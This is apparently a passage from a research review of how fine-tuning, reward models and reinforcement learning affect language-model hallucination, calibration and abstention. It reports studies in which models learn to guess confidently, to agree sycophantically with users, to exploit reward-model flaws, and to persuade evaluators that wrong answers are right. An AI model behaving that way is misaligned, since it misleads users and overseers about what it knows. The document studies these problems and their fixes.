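Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is located or who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the base model already had, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 were wrong. One unknown fact was that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County. The model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

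They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets containing different proportions of facts it didn't know. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-back test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed test accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and its test accuracy had fallen, with larger drops when more of the set was unknown facts.

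Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to these results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Learning unknown examples should lower accuracy by 8.3 percentage points multiplied by their share of the training set. In a set that is half known and half unknown, learning all the unknown examples should therefore lower accuracy by 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the set.

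Much of the damage was to well-known facts, those for which the model's most likely answer had always been right before fine-tuning. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on well-known ones fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. When it contained only well-known facts, accuracy on them stayed above 98%. The damage also spread to seven kinds of question not in the training set. The reader's objection to Schulman was therefore partly right. A model can learn new facts in fine-tuning, but it does so slowly and loses some of the old ones.

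Gekhman and colleagues take the results as support for Schulman's explanation, in which the model learns to give answers without having the facts. But none of the example answers in their main experiment was "I don't know", so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning made the model less likely to abstain. It measures a loss of accuracy, which could have other causes.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for those causes. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They first repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, all open models. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable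 when the training set contained only known facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on invented facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If practice in answering unknown questions caused the damage, both kinds of name should have led to it. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew sharply with the number of invented facts. Facts about places with random identifiers caused almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a main cause is interference, in which new facts overwrite old ones that the network represents in a similar way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a related finding by Sun and colleagues (2025).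 After learning new facts, a model gave the answers a higher probability even in irrelevant contexts.

This is good evidence that Schulman's argument doesn't explain lost facts, but weaker evidence against the argument itself, which is mainly about questions whose answers the model never had. A model might also learn to guess only when a name looks as strange as "Loc_fcfb42", and a test on real cities would not detect that.

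Interference can also be reduced directly. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the output of an earlier copy of itself, the loss from interference shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The penalty protects what the model has stored, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain on questions about facts it hasn't stored.

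### What a model does with unfamiliar questions

Schulman's argument implies that when a model is trained on example answers to questions beyond its knowledge, those answers should determine how it handles other such questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model that knows nothing about a question can still lower its loss by making a "blind guess", which ignores the question and reproduces the mix of answers from similar training examples.

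Their multiple-choice experiment used two training sets. In one, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were spread the same way, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On those unfamiliar questions, a model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of log 2, or 0.69, while one that gives each of the four letters a probability of 0.25 has a loss of log 4, or 1.39. Training on the second set therefore favours guessing B or C when a question is unfamiliar.

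The two fine-tuned models behaved as predicted on new questions. Both favoured the right letter when the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread across the letters, and the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and compared three versions of the training set. The first gave the right answer to every question. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the third used the same number of "I don't know" answers but placed them at random. On unfamiliar test questions, the model trained on the first version gave more and more wrong answers, and the model trained on the second increasingly abstained. The model trained on the third abstained too, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

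The comparison between the second and third models is the most useful, because their training sets contained the same number of abstentions and differed only in which questions received them. That difference determined whether the model abstained on the right questions. Example writers who put "I don't know" whenever they don't know the answer themselves produce a training set closer to the third model's, unless the gaps in their knowledge happen to match those of the model being trained.

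Kang and colleagues note that their explanation covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also fine-tuned each model for a single task, so a general assistant could behave differently.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers have to find out what a model doesn't know before they can write examples that answer the right questions with "I don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, describe three methods from 2024 that do this: R-Tuning, Idk-SFT and the honesty-oriented fine-tuning from *Alignment for Honesty*. The methods differ in detail but follow the same basic procedure.

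1. Collect questions with known right answers.
2. Put them to the model and compare its answers with the right ones.
3. Where the model succeeds, keep the right answer as the example. Where it fails, use "I don't know" instead.
4. Fine-tune the model on the combined set.

This recipe changes the example answer for Benedict's location from "Hubbard County" to "I don't know", although Hubbard County is correct. The example now reflects what the model has stored instead of what the writer knows.

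Gekhman and colleagues tested the recipe on their training set, in which half the examples were known to the model and half were unknown. They report the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those questions. The shares of all questions given below are calculated from these two figures.

| Example answers for unknown facts | Passes | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
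| Right answer | Best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Right answer | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the relabelled examples reduced wrong answers by 34.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.7. A penalty of about a fifth of a point per wrong answer would be enough for the abstaining model to score higher. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also stayed at 61.8% through 50 training passes, so the relabelling seems to have prevented the decline that came with learning unknown facts.

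Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random also lowers the error count, so a lower count alone would prove little. But random withholding would have left accuracy on the remaining answers at about 43%, and accuracy rose to 61.8%, so the model was abstaining mostly where it would have been wrong. It may have done so partly by question type, since the test used the same 12 types as the training set and some types may contain more unknown facts than others. Goldberg had warned that a rule such as never answering questions about people is only a weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown.

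Some of the lost right answers concern facts that the model knows unreliably. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, the base version of PaLM 2-S gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, with some sets of worked examples and Belmopan with others. If the developer counts such mixed results as a failure, the model learns to withhold an answer it often gets right. Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy on half-known facts like this one was 69.9% after fine-tuning on similar facts, compared with 60.1% after fine-tuning only on well-known ones. A developer who sets a strict standard for knowing therefore gives up answers that training could have improved.

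Probing also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model responses to sort their questions. Zhang and colleagues add that the labels are specific to the checkpoint, the saved version of the model, that produced them. If further pretraining teaches the model where Benedict is, the old "I don't know" label trains it to withhold a fact it now knows, as it did for model A in the Han Solo example. Reusing the labels for a different model carries the same risk. Training this way also fixes the model's coverage, so the developer can't adjust it afterwards by moving a confidence threshold. Later methods that reward abstention avoid the separate probing step, and Zhang and colleagues compare R-Tuning with two of them.

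### Longer answers

A single label doesn't work well for a biography, because a model may have some of the facts and lack others. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) edits the example answers claim by claim. In its method, Recall Rewrite, a second model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that agrees with it and at most two produce one that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the answer without the other claims, or replaces it with an abstention if too little is left.

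They applied this to 3,468 examples for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, and asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. They also tested an existing method, UNIT-cut, which drops claims to which the base model assigns low probability. The last column is calculated from the reported percentages and covers only claims that the checking model could judge.

| Fine-tuning examples | Abstentions | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
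|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones. According to Becker and colleagues, almost all the extra abstentions were on subjects that the ordinary model hallucinated about, although on a second test the model also abstained on some well-known subjects. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, without making the model abstain more. Long answers evidently contain unsupported claims partly because the examples teach the model to give so much detail, and a developer can reduce that detail separately.

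Recall Rewrite looks better on FActScore, the main score in this work, than in these counts, because FActScore gives every abstention a perfect score. FActScore rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Counting only the biographies the model wrote, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%.

Becker and colleagues also tested a seemingly simpler way to stay within the base model's knowledge, which was to use the model's own text as the examples. With this method, called FLAME, only 34.0% of the claims were supported. The base model's text contains errors, and fine-tuning on it may reinforce them.

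### From small experiments to commercial models

The fine-tuned copies in these experiments start from the same base model and differ mainly in their training examples, so the examples very likely cause the differences in their behavior. Becker and colleagues also report an effect on hallucination when they varied only the share of known claims. It is much harder to say how large such effects are in a commercial chatbot, because its developer may use far more examples covering many tasks, and reinforcement learning then changes the model again.

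The number of passes over the training data also matters. Most of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found came after the best stopping point, so a developer who stops early might see little of it. They caution, however, that a model learning many tasks may have no single best stopping point. In a test closer to ordinary practice, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen 2.5 model on 15,000 general instructions. Its accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below where it had started.

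More data alone doesn't seem to produce abstention. Becker and colleagues also fine-tuned their Qwen model on the much larger Tülu 3 collection, and it abstained on one of 500 biographies. Alibaba's fully post-trained version of the 4B model abstained on 243, nearly as many as the model trained with Recall Rewrite. Either labelled examples or rewards in a later training stage could have produced that number.

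Some developers have also changed their examples in response to this research. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta made sure the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3 matched what the model had learned in pretraining. The experiments with unedited examples may therefore describe a mistake that leading developers already try to avoid.

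## Studies of human preferences and reward models

RLHF pushes a model towards answering if a guess scores higher than an abstention when the model lacks the facts. Most of the research examines whether people and reward models prefer confident wording to hedged wording, which is a slightly different question.

### How training magnifies a preference

The ideal solution to the RLHF objective, with probabilities proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β), follows from rearranging the objective. For a single prompt, the objective is

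J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where both sums run over every possible response y. Since r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β))]

The products π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't usually add up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

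J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model in training. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Z is the same for every response to the prompt and cancels out of the odds:

π*(answer) / π*(abstention) = π₀(answer) / π₀(abstention) · e^((r_answer − r_abstention)/β)

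As an invented example, suppose that the reference model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, that the answer scores 0.5 higher, and that β is 0.1. The odds of answering become e^5, or about 148 to 1, and the abstention rate falls from 50% to 0.7%.

A lead of 0.5 is a mild preference. Under the formula used to fit reward models, 62% of raters would choose the answer. Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, so with a small β, the model almost always chooses what only a modest majority of raters prefer. The table, also with invented numbers, assumes even odds before training in each case.

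| Raters preferring the answer | Lead in reward | Odds of answering, β = 1 | Odds of answering, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 62% | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 59,000 to 1 |

The formula is the same for answers and abstentions. If abstentions scored 0.5 higher, it would give odds of 148 to 1 in favour of abstaining.

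In practice, training stops well short of this optimum because it runs for a limited number of steps and common algorithms restrict how much each step can change the model. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so training can't set the odds for each question separately. Developers may also stop early, because a model trained for too long learns to give responses that score highly only because of flaws in the reward model. The odds in the table therefore show the direction and strength of the training pressure, but they don't predict how often a released model abstains.

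Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rests on the same formula but needs no separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using the assistant's shift away from π₀ as the reward. The choice of pairs can determine whether answering earns a higher reward than abstaining. In a DPO experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), with β at 0.05, the preferred response to each trivia question was the training label and the rejected response was an empty string, so every pair favoured answering over giving no answer.

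### What people and reward models prefer

Users may dislike a refusal more than a false answer. In the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations, and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but these participants were still slightly less satisfied on average across all responses than those who saw no refusals. If raters judged responses this way, a reward model would learn to score a guess above an abstention. However, developers train reward models on comparisons rather than satisfaction ratings, and they can instruct raters to mark down false answers.

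The main evidence from human comparisons is about wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched four public datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, for "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain". Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% and 2.95%. A text with a weakener was therefore preferred about 47% of the time, and a text with a strengthener about 48%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

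That bias is statistically significant but small, and the compared texts differed in more than their hedging. Raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were also vaguer or less accurate. If the 47% did reflect only the hedging, it would correspond to a reward gap of about 0.12. At a β of 0.1, a perfectly optimized model that started with even odds between the two texts would then favor the other text over the hedged one by about 3 to 1.

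The reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedging much more heavily than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, using 30 common ways of opening a reply. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Taken literally, the gap of 5.9 between plain and weakened replies means that more than 99% of raters would choose the plain one, far more than did so in the datasets. The scores may be unreliable, because short replies about capitals may be unlike most of the text the reward model learned from. But an assistant is trained on the reward model's scores, not directly on the raters' milder preferences.

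People are also less likely to detect factual errors in more assertive responses, according to a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). A reply can sound confident even without explicit expressions of certainty. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's replies to hard trivia questions, the participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed uncertainty, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

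The OpenAssistant model is old, and Zhou and colleagues tested chatbots in 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. They took right and wrong answers to questions from four benchmarks and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of them. A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

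Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers, and subtracting it. Afterwards, each reward model tended to favour hedged answers on questions where it had ranked a wrong answer above the right one, and direct answers where it had ranked them correctly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%, so reward models evidently don't need the penalty on hedging to judge responses well.

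However, a model that hedges still answers the question, and this audit didn't include a plain "I don't know". Audits that directly compare the scores of abstentions and wrong answers are hard to find, although the formula requires that comparison. Abstentions might score lower than hedged answers because they contain less information, or higher because raters punish the errors they notice.

### Agreement with the user

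Raters also favour sycophantic responses, meaning ones that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four text-generation tasks. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic response above a correct one.

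Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested then favored the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Even one of the newest, built on Llama 3.1, did so in 58% of cases.

Sycophancy could lead a model to answer when it should not. If a question assumes something false, the agreeable response is to accept the assumption and answer. A model that has correctly said it doesn't know may also give an answer when the user insists. But sycophancy could also make a model withdraw a right answer, or abstain when the user suggests that nobody could know, so its overall effect on abstention isn't obvious.

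RLHF is probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, covering the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. These included checkpoints taken after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, so the behaviour can appear before a model is trained on any preference comparisons.

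### Effects on the trained model

A reward model's bias affects the language model only if training passes it on. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 and found that the base and supervised versions produced more weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), while the RLHF version produced more strengtheners. This is consistent with RLHF discouraging hedging, but the versions may have differed in other ways.

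Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the link by changing the reward model. They first took pairs of better and worse responses from the original RewardBench and added a stated confidence to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When a reward model compared two copies of the same response, it consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even if the response was the worse of its pair. A model trained with DPO did the same when they used it as a reward model.

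Leng and colleagues then trained supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. Across six sets of test questions, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but made the models' stated confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. In a second version, they adjusted the reward model to favour high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones, which improved calibration. On school mathematics problems, the adjusted Llama model's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

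The adjusted training also included prompts that asked for a confidence score, which alone could have improved calibration. To check, Leng and colleagues trained another version on the same prompts with the original reward model, and its calibration was worse. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias changes the confidence a trained model states. The models still gave an answer and then a number from 0 to 10, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they would have abstained more often.

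Training can also teach a model to persuade raters when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared an imperfect training reward with an ideal one on question answering and programming. The ideal reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, increased correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, this reward gave the model no incentive to explain itself well, and unconvincing explanations led evaluators to mark its answers "unsure". The study concludes that the imperfect reward taught the model to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and convince them that wrong answers were right. A persuasive guess may therefore score higher than an honest abstention when a rater can't check the answer, though neither task measured abstention.

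### GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training affects confidence is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A calibration plot groups a model's predictions by the probability the model gave them and shows how often each group was right. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. GPT-4's points were close to the diagonal before post-training and further away afterwards. The report names RLHF but gives no further details of the training method, so the plots can't show how much of the change came from RLHF and how much from other parts of post-training.

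The plots also cover only multiple-choice questions, where a program can read off the probability of each option. The probability of a free-form answer is split between its many possible wordings. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) has the same limit, since it tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. Multiple-choice questions don't usually offer "I don't know" as an option, so a model can be badly calibrated on them and still abstain sensibly in conversation, or the reverse.

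Even an unbiased reward model can be expected to cause some loss of calibration. Suppose a base model assigns a 60% probability to a battle having taken place in May and 40% to June. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives exactly those probabilities, but a reward for correct answers is highest when it always answers May. Training on the reward therefore pushes the probability of May towards 100%. The model is then right more often, but its probabilities no longer match its accuracy.

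Comparisons between training stages fit this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. In *Know When You're Wrong*, supervised fine-tuning of a small Qwen model gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made calibration worse.

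A model may still have information about which of its answers are doubtful after post-training. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated until they tuned a single temperature. The temperature is a number that divides all of a model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a higher one makes the probabilities less extreme. If changing one number can correct the probabilities, post-training has mostly made them too extreme, and a developer could still use them to decide when the model should abstain.

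More recent results on open-ended questions are less reassuring. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061. A confidence threshold of 0.95 or lower would not filter out any of these errors.

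Part of the increase comes from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work tested post-trained models only in this format, so the format might cause some of the miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that such models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Huang and colleagues counted the same kind of high-confidence error in three post-trained models, with and without the chat format.

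| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but these counts don't support that. Removing the chat format eliminated about 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the counts differ from those in the main experiment, where the post-trained Qwen3-8B made 1,768 high-confidence errors. Preference training seems to contribute, since limiting how far DPO could separate preferred from rejected responses reduced these errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO.

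### From confident wording to guessing

There is good evidence that reward models prefer confident wording, but it is an inference that this preference makes current assistants guess. The inference assumes that reward models that penalize hedged answers such as "I think it's May" also penalize "I don't know", and that the reward models behind commercial assistants resemble the open ones in these studies, most of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers have also known about the bias for years and may have corrected for it.

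*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. This fits the inference but doesn't establish it, because supervised fine-tuning on unhedged examples could produce the same pattern, as could selecting models on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

Some evidence points the other way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the output should contain only information from the input. InstructGPT had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how much RLHF contributed. The result is also for tasks in which a rater can catch an invention by checking the supplied text, which isn't possible when a model invents someone's birthday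 in answer to a question.

*AbstentionBench* comes closer to isolating preference training, because it tested the Tülu 3 models after each stage. Where post-training improved abstention, the gains tended to come through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Abstention declined on questions with missing context, including a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training therefore doesn't seem to have made these models more likely to answer in general. But *AbstentionBench* counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstentions, and many of its questions rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or have no known answer. A model can learn to recognise such questions from their wording, but this doesn't help it with an ordinary question about a birthday it never learned.

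## Experiments on rewarding and penalising answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, researchers set the reward for answering "I don't know" directly, instead of having a reward model learn it from raters. They can vary this reward across training runs, then count how often each resulting model abstains and how often it is wrong.

### Rewards for correctness alone

When training rewards only correct answers, an abstention scores no better than an error, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this reward affects abstention in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, with prompts that told them to reply "I don't know" if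 they didn't know. On 600 unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Abstention rates fell for all four models on all three sets, and 11 of the 12 rates ended below 10%. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax.

One of their problems originally described consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1. Someone erases a number, the rest average 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased one. The altered version doesn't give the starting number, so the set could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained on the ordinary reward assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

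To train models to abstain when they should, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy was lower than after ordinary training, at 85% instead of 90% on school mathematics and 50% instead of 57% on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

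The retrained Qwen model also abstained on 99% of a set of factual questions without known answers, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model may have abstained on most non-mathematical questions. The tests also don't show how it would treat an ordinary factual question whose answer it had never learned.

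### Telling a finished model about the penalty

If models abstained more when a prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, retraining would be unnecessary. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this on 11 frontier models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The prompts allowed abstention, set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and told the model to maximise its expected score. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

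The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override what training has taught. That goes further than their evidence, since they didn't vary how these models were trained. It also fits poorly with the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which changing the instructions greatly altered how often GPT-5-mini abstained on SimpleQA. The questions may explain some of the difference, because a model may have no information about an obscure date but can always work through a mathematics problem to some answer.

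### Putting the penalty into the reward

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained models with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose the same scoring rule for benchmarks. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above L/(1 + L).

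The first test used logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 of these puzzles, each copy with a different penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and got less than 2% wrong overall. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

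Abstaining on every puzzle was far from the best strategy, even with a penalty of 20 per error. When Mohamadi and colleagues applied that penalty to the answers of a model trained with a penalty of 10, it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for total abstention. During training, that model had also abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but the rate fell to 10% by step 300.

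They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the others.

| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed 5 wrong answers per 100 problems, along with one right answer. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed only 3.5 more wrong answers, along with nearly 25 right ones. This second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

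A model that abstains on a puzzle may solve it on another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts at each puzzle, stopping when it first gave an answer. Its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Retrying can help a model find a solution it missed, but not recall a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthday.

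A single model that adjusts to the penalty would be more convenient than one model per penalty, and it would have the behavioural calibration that Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to reward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on MATH, giving a random penalty in the prompt for each problem. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained only on the average penalty of 3.6 scored slightly better than the one trained on random penalties.

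### A penalty of one point

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to factual questions with a penalty of 1. Answering then earns more reward on average than declining when the chance of being right is above 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

TruthRL uses the common algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. Take again eight responses: one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The lucky guess now earns 1, each wrong guess −1 and the abstention 0, so the average is −0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.70. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the lucky guess scores +2.3, each wrong guess −0.5 and the abstention +0.9, up from −0.4 under the right-or-wrong reward. Training therefore makes abstaining more likely on this question. If six of the eight responses are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is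 0.625. The abstention is then below average, so training makes abstaining less likely.

Wei and colleagues tested this on two open models and four sets of factual questions. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
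| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, so the hallucination tax extends to factual questions. TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers and lost very few right ones.

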